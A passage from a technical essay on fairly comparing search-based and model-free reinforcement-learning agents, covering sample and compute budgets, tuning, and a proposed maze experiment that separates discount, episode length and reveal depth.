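|---|---|
| SimPLe and Rainbow tuned for a million interactions | SimPLe ahead on almost all games |
| First version of SimPLe and retuned Rainbow | Rainbow ahead on 17 of 26 |
| Improved SimPLe and retuned Rainbow | 13 games each |

*Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) also found no clear winner between SimPLe, a model-based agent, and a retuned Rainbow. SimPLe's apparent advantage in data efficiency had come largely from how Kaiser and colleagues had tuned Rainbow.

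The tie applies only to samples. SimPLe trained on 15.2 million simulated steps, while van Hasselt and colleagues' Rainbow replayed 3.2 million stored ones. The 2020 study estimates that SimPLe needs almost four times as many network updates as retuned Rainbow, not counting the training of the video model. It also cites a full training time of more than three weeks for SimPLe. Kaiser and colleagues report that their model takes about 32 milliseconds to produce a frame, compared with 0.4 for the Atari emulator. Rainbow would therefore have a large advantage at equal compute. That is arguably the fairer comparison for Atari, since the emulator produces real frames so quickly. Equal samples would make more sense on a physical robot, where each step takes time and can cause damage.

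### Why the sample budget can decide the winner

Kaiser and colleagues also tried larger sample budgets, and by 500,000 interactions SimPLe was only level with PPO trained on the real games. More generally, the survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) says that agents with learned models tend to need fewer samples than model-free agents but to reach lower final scores. A study can therefore favour either kind of agent by stopping early or late.

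The same thing happens to agents that plan when they act. *Benchmarking Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 comparison of many algorithms, found that PETS, which plans with a learned model before each action, stopped improving after 400,000 steps, at a score far below what it achieved with the task's exact dynamics. The study calls this the "dynamics bottleneck". If a model-free agent overtakes PETS after that point, the cause may be the quality of PETS's learned model, and the task may still reward looking ahead. Researchers should therefore plot scores against the number of samples.

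The benchmark also compared three planning horizons, using the same number of candidate plans for each. With that number fixed, looking further ahead covers a smaller share of the possible plans and takes more compute. In the 8-step puzzle, 256 candidates can cover every possible sequence of four moves but only 0.4% of the sequences of eight, and each eight-move candidate takes twice as many model calls as a four-move one.

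### Trading training for search in Hex

If training and search can substitute for each other, we can measure the value of search by how much training it replaces. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, did this for Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens to try to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. AlphaZero learns by playing against itself and uses tree search to improve on its network's moves. Every agent trained with trees of 64 nodes. Jones then tested saved agents from the 9×9 board with trees of 1 to 512 nodes.

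Larger trees made the same agent substantially stronger. But using ten times as much training compute could cut test-time compute by a factor of about 15 without loss of strength, down to a single-node tree. The relation is linear on a log-log scale, so cutting test-time compute by a factor of k takes about k^0.85 times as much training compute. Replacing a 64-node search with a single node, using the same size of network, would therefore take about 34 times as much training compute.

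Which agent wins therefore depends on the training budget. With equal training, an agent that searches 64 nodes beats one that searches a single node, but the single-node agent should win if it gets more than 34 times as much training. The extra training is done once, while search adds computation to every move, so the better choice depends partly on how often the agent will play.

Jones had expected test-time compute to be much cheaper than training compute. On reflection, he suggests that search only has to find a good move for the current position, while training has to prepare for all positions. His explanation resembles Hubinger and colleagues' argument that search helps more when an environment has more instances.

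Jones's exchange rate doesn't show that a network could do without any search, because even the agents he tested with one node had learned from games played with 64-node search. He also measured the rate only on the 9×9 board, so we don't know whether search replaces more training in longer games. Repeating the measurement at several game lengths would address the question about search more directly than comparing agents at one arbitrary budget.

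Such an experiment would need to adjust training to the size of the task. Jones found that the compute needed for perfect play rises sevenfold each time the board grows by one row and one column. Going from 5×5 to 9×9 multiplies it by about 2,400, while the maximum number of moves rises only from 25 to 81. The larger board also offers more choices at each move, so length isn't the only cause. With the same training compute on both boards, the agent on the larger one would be much further from perfect play, and that alone could raise search gain.

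The training side of Jones's result seems to hold in other games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar scaling with compute in Connect Four and Pentago.

Counting nodes is enough to equalise compute when every agent uses the same network, but a larger network needs more operations per node. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) puts one of Jones's agents at about 4.12 million operations per node, or 264 million for a 64-node search. An agent whose network needs twice as many operations per node could search only 32 nodes with the same compute.

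More search can't always make up for a weak policy or value function. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tested agents on 13×13 Hex. A PPO policy with search beat the same policy without search in 81.1% to 99.6% of games. But a heuristic policy beat the PPO policy every time when neither used search, and search with the heuristic beat search with PPO in every game, for all five seeds and at every search budget tested. The large gain from adding search to PPO is therefore weak evidence of how strong a reactive policy for this game can be.

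### Tuning both agents

Unequal tuning can create a difference between agents even when all the other budgets match. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Give each agent the same number of trials, such as 50 combinations of settings, with the same number of training runs for each.
2. Use the same ranges for settings that both agents have, including the learning rate, batch size and discount factor. Count the planner's own settings within the search agent's 50 trials.
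3. Repeat the tuning for each task length and training budget.
4. Choose the best settings on one set of random seeds and task layouts. Then retrain both agents with new seeds and test them on fresh instances.
5. Report every retrained run and a confidence interval for the difference between the agents.

Extra tuning trials raise an agent's best score even when the settings make no difference. Suppose every combination of settings has the same true score, and random variation between runs has a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the best of 5 trials scores about 6 points above the true score, and the best of 50 about 11. The agent with more trials then appears to lead by about 5 points, purely by chance. Retraining with new seeds removes this false lead.

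Giving both agents the same number of tuning trials doesn't equalise tuning compute. In the example above, each of the search agent's trials uses 4.8 times as much compute as the other agent's if both use the same number of samples. The search agent also has more settings to tune, such as the depth of the search and how strongly it favours untried moves. Leaving these at values from earlier work could handicap it. Jones found that the best value for the setting that controls exploration was about 1/16, while previous work had used 2. He wasn't sure whether this was due to his version of the search or something else about his set-up.

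The best discount factor γ depends on the amount of data and, in *POMRL* (2022), also on prior knowledge of the dynamics. An agent with an accurate model might therefore do best with a higher γ than an agent without one, so γ needs tuning for both agents.

Confidence intervals matter because runs with identical settings can differ widely. In one set of five SimPLe runs on Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, the average was 12.8 and the standard deviation was 17.2. A standard 95% interval for that average extends from about −9 to beyond the maximum score. Kaiser and colleagues tried three discount factors for SimPLe, which averaged 5.2, −2.5 and −2.9 on the same game. Their standard deviations were 7 to 15, so Pong alone couldn't show which was best. Kaiser and colleagues also note that the best of five runs was often much better than the average and beat the average human score on six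 games. Reporting only the best runs would have made SimPLe look far more reliable than it was.

Zheng and colleagues handled this variation more carefully. They repeatedly resampled their training runs, recorded the best settings each time, and fitted their scaling laws to all of these settings instead of a single one. When comparing network sizes, they trained each with ten seeds and averaged the middle half of the scores, so that one unusually good or bad run couldn't determine the result.

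Even a well-tuned comparison may hold only for the version of the task it tested. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) compared agents on two versions of Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot learns to hop. Two model-based agents matched or beat model-free ones on the OpenAI Gym version but earned no reward on the DeepMind Control version. The Gym version ends an episode early when the robot falls, but removing this rule hurt only one of the two agents, so it doesn't explain most of the difference. TD-MPC2, which also uses a model, does well on the DeepMind Control version, so someone who had tested only the other two agents there might have blamed model-based learning in general.

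## Designing a test that varies one horizon at a time

A comparison between long and short tasks can be unfair even with equal budgets and tuning if the tasks also differ in other ways. A longer version of a game usually has more choices, later rewards and a bigger map, and any of these could change how much search helps. A forum comment on the question *How do agents learn with horizon length, or time of tasks?* similarly complains that most studies of scaling use games whose length is fixed or depends on the opponent's strength, so they can't show what length does by itself.

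To find out which definition of horizon predicts search gain, experimenters need tasks that let them change one measure of horizon while holding the others constant. Existing test suites only partly allow this.

### What existing suites vary

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron et al., 2019) introduced bsuite, a collection of small diagnostic tasks. In the "umbrella length" task, episodes last between 1 and 100 steps but only the first decision matters, so lengthening an episode adds steps without adding choices that matter.

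Another task, "deep sea", is an N-by-N grid in which the agent moves down one row per step and chooses left or right. It earns the main reward only by going right every time. Osband and colleagues varied N from 10 to 50. Increasing N lengthens both the episode and the solution, and over this range it cuts the chance of finding the reward at random from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10¹⁵. Of the three algorithms they compared, only Bootstrapped DQN, which was designed for exploration, handled large grids. This result concerns how an agent first finds the reward. The correct actions are the same in every episode, so a trained agent can repeat them.

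A third task tests memory. The agent sees a clue at the first step and has to act on it at the last step. A recurrent agent did well up to 30 steps and no better than chance beyond that, because its training passed information back through only 30 steps. Length therefore hurt performance for a reason unrelated to lookahead.

Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *MDP Playground*, argue that an experimenter can't control bsuite's factors individually. Their task generator has separate settings for the delay before a reward, the length of the sequence that earns it, and the diameter, which is the largest distance between two states. In tasks with eight states, DQN, Rainbow and A3C all did worse with longer delays and longer sequences, especially longer sequences. They did worse because they lacked memory. They chose actions from the current state alone, but with a delay of d steps and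 a rewarded sequence of n, an agent needs the last n + d observations and actions to act optimally.

The generator's settings aren't fully independent. It divides the number of states by the diameter to get the number of actions. With eight states, raising the diameter from 2 to 4 cuts the actions from four to two, so the longer task has fewer branches. Rajan and colleagues also varied how long each action lasts, which changes the number of decisions in the same physical task. Scores peaked at an intermediate duration, and tuning it improved some results on simulated robots by as much as 100%. Splitting a task into finer steps is therefore a poor way to lengthen it.

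*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduces Sokoban to a straight corridor with one box and varies the corridor's length from 5 to 100. The accuracy of three reasoning language models from 2025 declined once the solution needed more than about 25 moves, even though the corridor offered almost no choice of moves. Monti and colleagues suggest that small errors in counting squares compound, as in Sinha and colleagues' formula. Giving the models an external planner helped only modestly, which is some evidence that length alone doesn't make search valuable. But the models first had to describe the corridor to the planner, and mistakes in those descriptions could have limited its benefit.

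In mazes, longer paths tend to have more junctions. *MazeEval* (2025) increases grid size, the number of decision points and the number of dead ends together. *Video Models Reason Early* (2026) keeps maze size fixed and moves the goal. Its video-generating models solved 7.5% of mazes with the goal in the far corner and 62.2% with the goal in a random place. The paper attributes the gap entirely to path length, but a route to the far corner may also pass more junctions. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) separates size from branching by generating 50 mazes for each of seven sizes and three difficulty levels. However, each difficulty level combines the number of decision points, the density of dead ends and the length of the false branches.

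Suites for tool-using agents have the same problem. *UltraHorizon* (2025) lengthens a task by raising the number of hidden rules the agent must discover, from one to five. The paper attributes the resulting sharp drop in performance mainly to length, but each extra rule also gives the agent more to remember. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) rightly requires measures that don't depend on the agent, but it extends its tasks by increasing their "compositional depth", which can add dependencies as well as steps.

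No published study appears to have crossed discount, episode length and solution depth in one experiment, let alone measured search gain for every combination.

### An illustrative maze experiment

The experiment below is an illustration that nobody has run. Each maze consists of rooms joined by one-way doors, and the agent sees the whole map from the start. The route to the goal passes eight junctions. At each one, the agent chooses among three doors, only one of which leads toward the goal. Behind a wrong door it keeps choosing among three doors, but every path there ends in a closed room, which ends the episode. The reveal depth is the number of choices, counting the wrong one, before the agent reaches that closed room. After the eighth junction, a corridor of forced moves leads to the goal, which gives the only reward. Every episode has a new maze.

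The one-way doors prevent the agent from undoing a mistake. *Lost in the Grid* (2026), a benchmark for models that read images, notes that an agent can undo every move in its mazes. A wrong turn there only wastes time, so an agent could succeed by trying each door and walking back when it is wrong.

| Control | Levels | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Training discount, γ | 0.958, 0.989 and 1 | The mazes |
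| Solution length | 16 or 64 moves: 8 choices, then 8 or 56 forced moves | Number of choices and reveal depth |
| Reveal depth | 2, 4 or 8 choices, giving 9, 81 or 6,561 sequences at the first junction | Number of choices and solution length |

This gives 18 combinations. Every maze has eight junctions, so an agent choosing at random has a 1 in 6,561 (3⁸) chance of reaching the goal on each attempt. Laidlaw and colleagues' upper bound on the effective horizon is nearly the same for the short mazes (10.1) and the long ones (10.4).

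Reveal depth is a property of the maze, while lookahead depth also depends on the agent. The two are equal if the agent's value function distinguishes closed rooms from open ones but provides no other information. A better value function would reduce the lookahead depth, so the experimenter should still measure that depth for each trained agent.

The map must not give the answer away, and there are at least three ways it could:

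- With a separate room for every sequence, a maze of reveal depth 8 would need more than 52,000 rooms behind its wrong doors, compared with 64 at reveal depth 2. Letting paths share rooms reduces the larger figure to 352, and unreachable rooms can bring every map to the same size. (A planner that recognises shared rooms then has far fewer than 6,561 cases to check, so the study must say whether its planner does.)
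- The pattern of shared rooms might mark the wrong doors. To check this, the experimenter can train a classifier on the part of the map that lies fewer choices ahead than the reveal depth. It should pick the right door only a third of the time.
- An agent could trace the route backward from the goal. If each junction has only one entrance, this involves no choices at all. Adding unreachable rooms with doors into the route makes the backward path branch too.

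### Training and the three agents

The simplest plan is to train each agent on a mixture of all six kinds of maze, with equal numbers of episodes. Training on one length and testing on another would confuse the results. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a small language model trained on 4-step workflows completed all the 4-step workflows, 25% of the 8-step ones and none of the 16-step ones. In the same paper, 800 example actions make up 200 workflows of 4 steps but only 50 of 16, so equal numbers of actions would give unequal practice at each length.

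With a mixture, three discounts and five random seeds require 15 training runs for each type of network. Training separately for all 18 combinations would require 90. The experimenter then compares three agents on the same fresh mazes:

- the trained policy alone
- the same policy and value function with tree search, using an exact simulator
- a deeper reactive network that uses as much computation per action as the search agent.

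All three are scored by undiscounted success. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends using the same evaluation discount for every algorithm. It also cites evidence that experiment length can change how algorithms rank, which is a reason to measure search gain at several points in training.

The test needs several levels of search budget. Checking every sequence takes 12 simulated moves at reveal depth 2, 120 at depth 4 and 9,840 at depth 8. With a budget of 120 moves, search can check every sequence at depths 2 and 4, but at depth 8 it has to rely on the policy and value function. Gain might then rise from depth 2 to depth 4 and fall at depth 8 because the budget ran out. The deeper network could be given the same compute as the 120-move search, which is about 121 forward passes per action. It doesn't need 121 times as many weights if it repeats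 its layers.

The maximum search depth also matters. *AquaMend* (2026), which studies how robots and similar agents check uncertain beliefs, includes a small test of its effect. With four beliefs to check, looking three observations ahead matched an exact planner's expected risk of 3.484, while looking two ahead gave 3.679. With six beliefs, looking two or three ahead gave the same expected risk as a short-sighted rule, 4.000, while the exact planner reached 3.750. Lookahead that stopped short of the full chain of evidence sometimes gave no benefit. In the mazes, search gain might likewise stay near zero until the search reaches the reveal depth, then jump.

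### Why changing length alone is not enough

Lengthening a maze also lowers the goal's value to a learner that discounts future rewards. The table shows the weight γⁿ on a reward n steps away.

| γ | Goal 16 steps away | Goal 64 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 44% | 3.8% |
| 0.958 | 50% | 6% |
| 0.989 | 84% | 49% |
| 0.99 | 85% | 53% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

If the experimenter keeps γ at 0.95 and lengthens the maze from 16 moves to 64, the goal's weight falls by a factor of almost 12, so a rise in search gain could come from the extra moves or from the goal's lower weight. Keeping the weight at about one half for both lengths means raising γ from 0.958 to 0.989, which lengthens the discount horizon from about 24 steps to about 91. For any γ below 1, changing length alone can't separate the effect of length from the effect of discounting.

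The experiment therefore trains agents at both of these discounts and tests each agent on both lengths. It also includes γ = 1, where length doesn't affect the goal's weight. Park and colleagues also used no discounting in their combination lock. A wrong action in that task is revealed immediately, so the reveal depth is always 1.

Choosing a single discount factor in advance would be risky because the evidence conflicts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), where agents learn to adjust the settings of another algorithm, suggests that performance tends to fall when the discount horizon is shorter than the episode. By contrast, *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022) found that PPO scored better with lower discount factors on three tasks of up to 2,000 steps, even though the score was undiscounted and γ = 0.99 leaves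 a reward 1,000 steps away with only 0.004% of its weight.

### Where to put the forced moves

The 48 extra moves in the long mazes have different effects depending on where they go.

| Position | Effect |
|---|---|
| Before the first junction | A recurrent network gets extra time to compute before it must choose, but the reward is no further from any choice |
| Between a wrong door and its closed rooms | The planner must look more steps ahead, through the same number of sequences |
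| After the last junction | The reward comes later, but the closed rooms are as near as before |

The main experiment uses the last position. Spreading the forced moves along the route instead would increase length and lookahead together. For example, with seven forced moves after every choice, a wrong turn at reveal depth 2 would take 16 steps to detect. There would still be only nine sequences, but a planner limited to eight steps would miss every closed room, and one without that limit would need 96 simulated moves instead of 12.

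The middle position is still useful as a separate test because it distinguishes distance from branching. With three forced moves after each choice, a reveal depth of 2 puts the closed rooms eight steps away. A reveal depth of 8 with no forced moves puts them at the same distance, but the planner then faces 6,561 sequences instead of nine. Similar gains in both mazes would suggest that the gain depends on distance, while a much larger gain in the second would suggest that it depends on branching.

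Forced moves can also matter for a network that plans internally, because it may extend its plan only a few squares at a time. Bush and colleagues built Sokoban levels with corridors of different lengths for this reason. They expected an agent that searches to need more thinking steps for longer corridors.

### What each definition predicts

Each column below gives the prediction if search gain depends only on that measure.

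| Change | Discount horizon | Episode length | Reveal depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ rises from 0.958 to 0.989, same mazes | Gain rises | No change | No change |
| Length rises from 16 to 64 moves at γ = 1 | No change | Gain rises | No change |
| Reveal depth rises from 2 to 8, same length and γ | No change | No change | Gain rises |

The gain from search may rise with length at γ = 0.958 but not at γ = 1. In that case, the value function probably learned little from a goal discounted to 6% of its weight, and search made up for it. If the gain rises with length at γ = 1 too, the case for length is stronger, but information about the goal still has to pass back through 48 more steps during training, so the experimenter should retrain with multi-step updates. If the gain then no longer rises with length, the earlier rise came from how the value function was learned.

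Gain might also rise with reveal depth while the deeper reactive network does as well as the search agent. That would mean deep choices need computation before the agent acts, and that a network can do it without an external planner. It would then be worth running the checks for internal search on that network. If the deeper network does worse than the search agent, the result is harder to interpret, because training may have failed to find a policy that the network could represent.

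### Ceilings and precision

Success requires eight correct choices in a row, so the same improvement in accuracy per choice can raise the success rate by very different amounts. Suppose search raises the accuracy of each choice by five percentage points. If accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, the success rate rises from 43% to 66%. If accuracy rises from 50% to 55%, the success rate rises only from 0.4% to 0.8%. Readers who saw only the success rates might conclude that search was useless in the second case, so a study should report the accuracy of each choice too.

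Search can appear to help more on long tasks only because the policy alone fails them more often. If the policy alone solves 90% of short mazes and 60% of long ones, search can add at most 10 percentage points on the short mazes and 40 on the long ones. Experimenters can avoid this problem by comparing saved versions of the agent at which the policy alone has the same success rate on both lengths, so that search has equal room to help.

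With 1,000 mazes, the difference between success rates of 60% and 70% has a standard error of about 2.1 points if each agent gets its own mazes. Giving both agents the same mazes usually reduces the error. If search alone solves 150 mazes and the policy alone solves 50, the standard error is about 1.4 points. Small test sets are too imprecise for this comparison. MazeEval has five mazes per size, and *Lost in the Grid* has 25 for each combination of board size and path length. At a success rate of 50%, the standard errors are about 22 points for five mazes and 10 points for 25.

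The predictions are about changes in gain, which are harder to measure than the gains themselves. If two gains each have a standard error of 2.1 points, the difference between them has a standard error of about 3 points, so a rise in gain from 10 points to 15 could easily be due to chance.

Testing on more mazes won't remove the variation between training runs. If the true gain varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average over five runs has a standard error of at least 2.2 points, even with a million mazes. The mixture helps because every agent meets all six kinds of maze. The experimenter can calculate the effect of length or reveal depth within each run and average over runs, so an agent that is unusually good or bad on every maze has less influence on the result. Each discount needs its own training runs, so comparisons between discounts don't have this advantage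 and may need more than five seeds.

If search doesn't help in any condition, the experimenter should first check how the policy scores without it. If the policy scores near 100%, either the mazes are too easy for this network or the network has learned to plan by itself, and the experimenter should repeat the test with a shallower network. If the score is middling, an exhaustive search of 9,840 simulated moves should still find the right door at every junction, as long as the value function gives every open room a positive value. If the search misses the right door, the planner or the value function is at fault, and the result isn't evidence about horizon.
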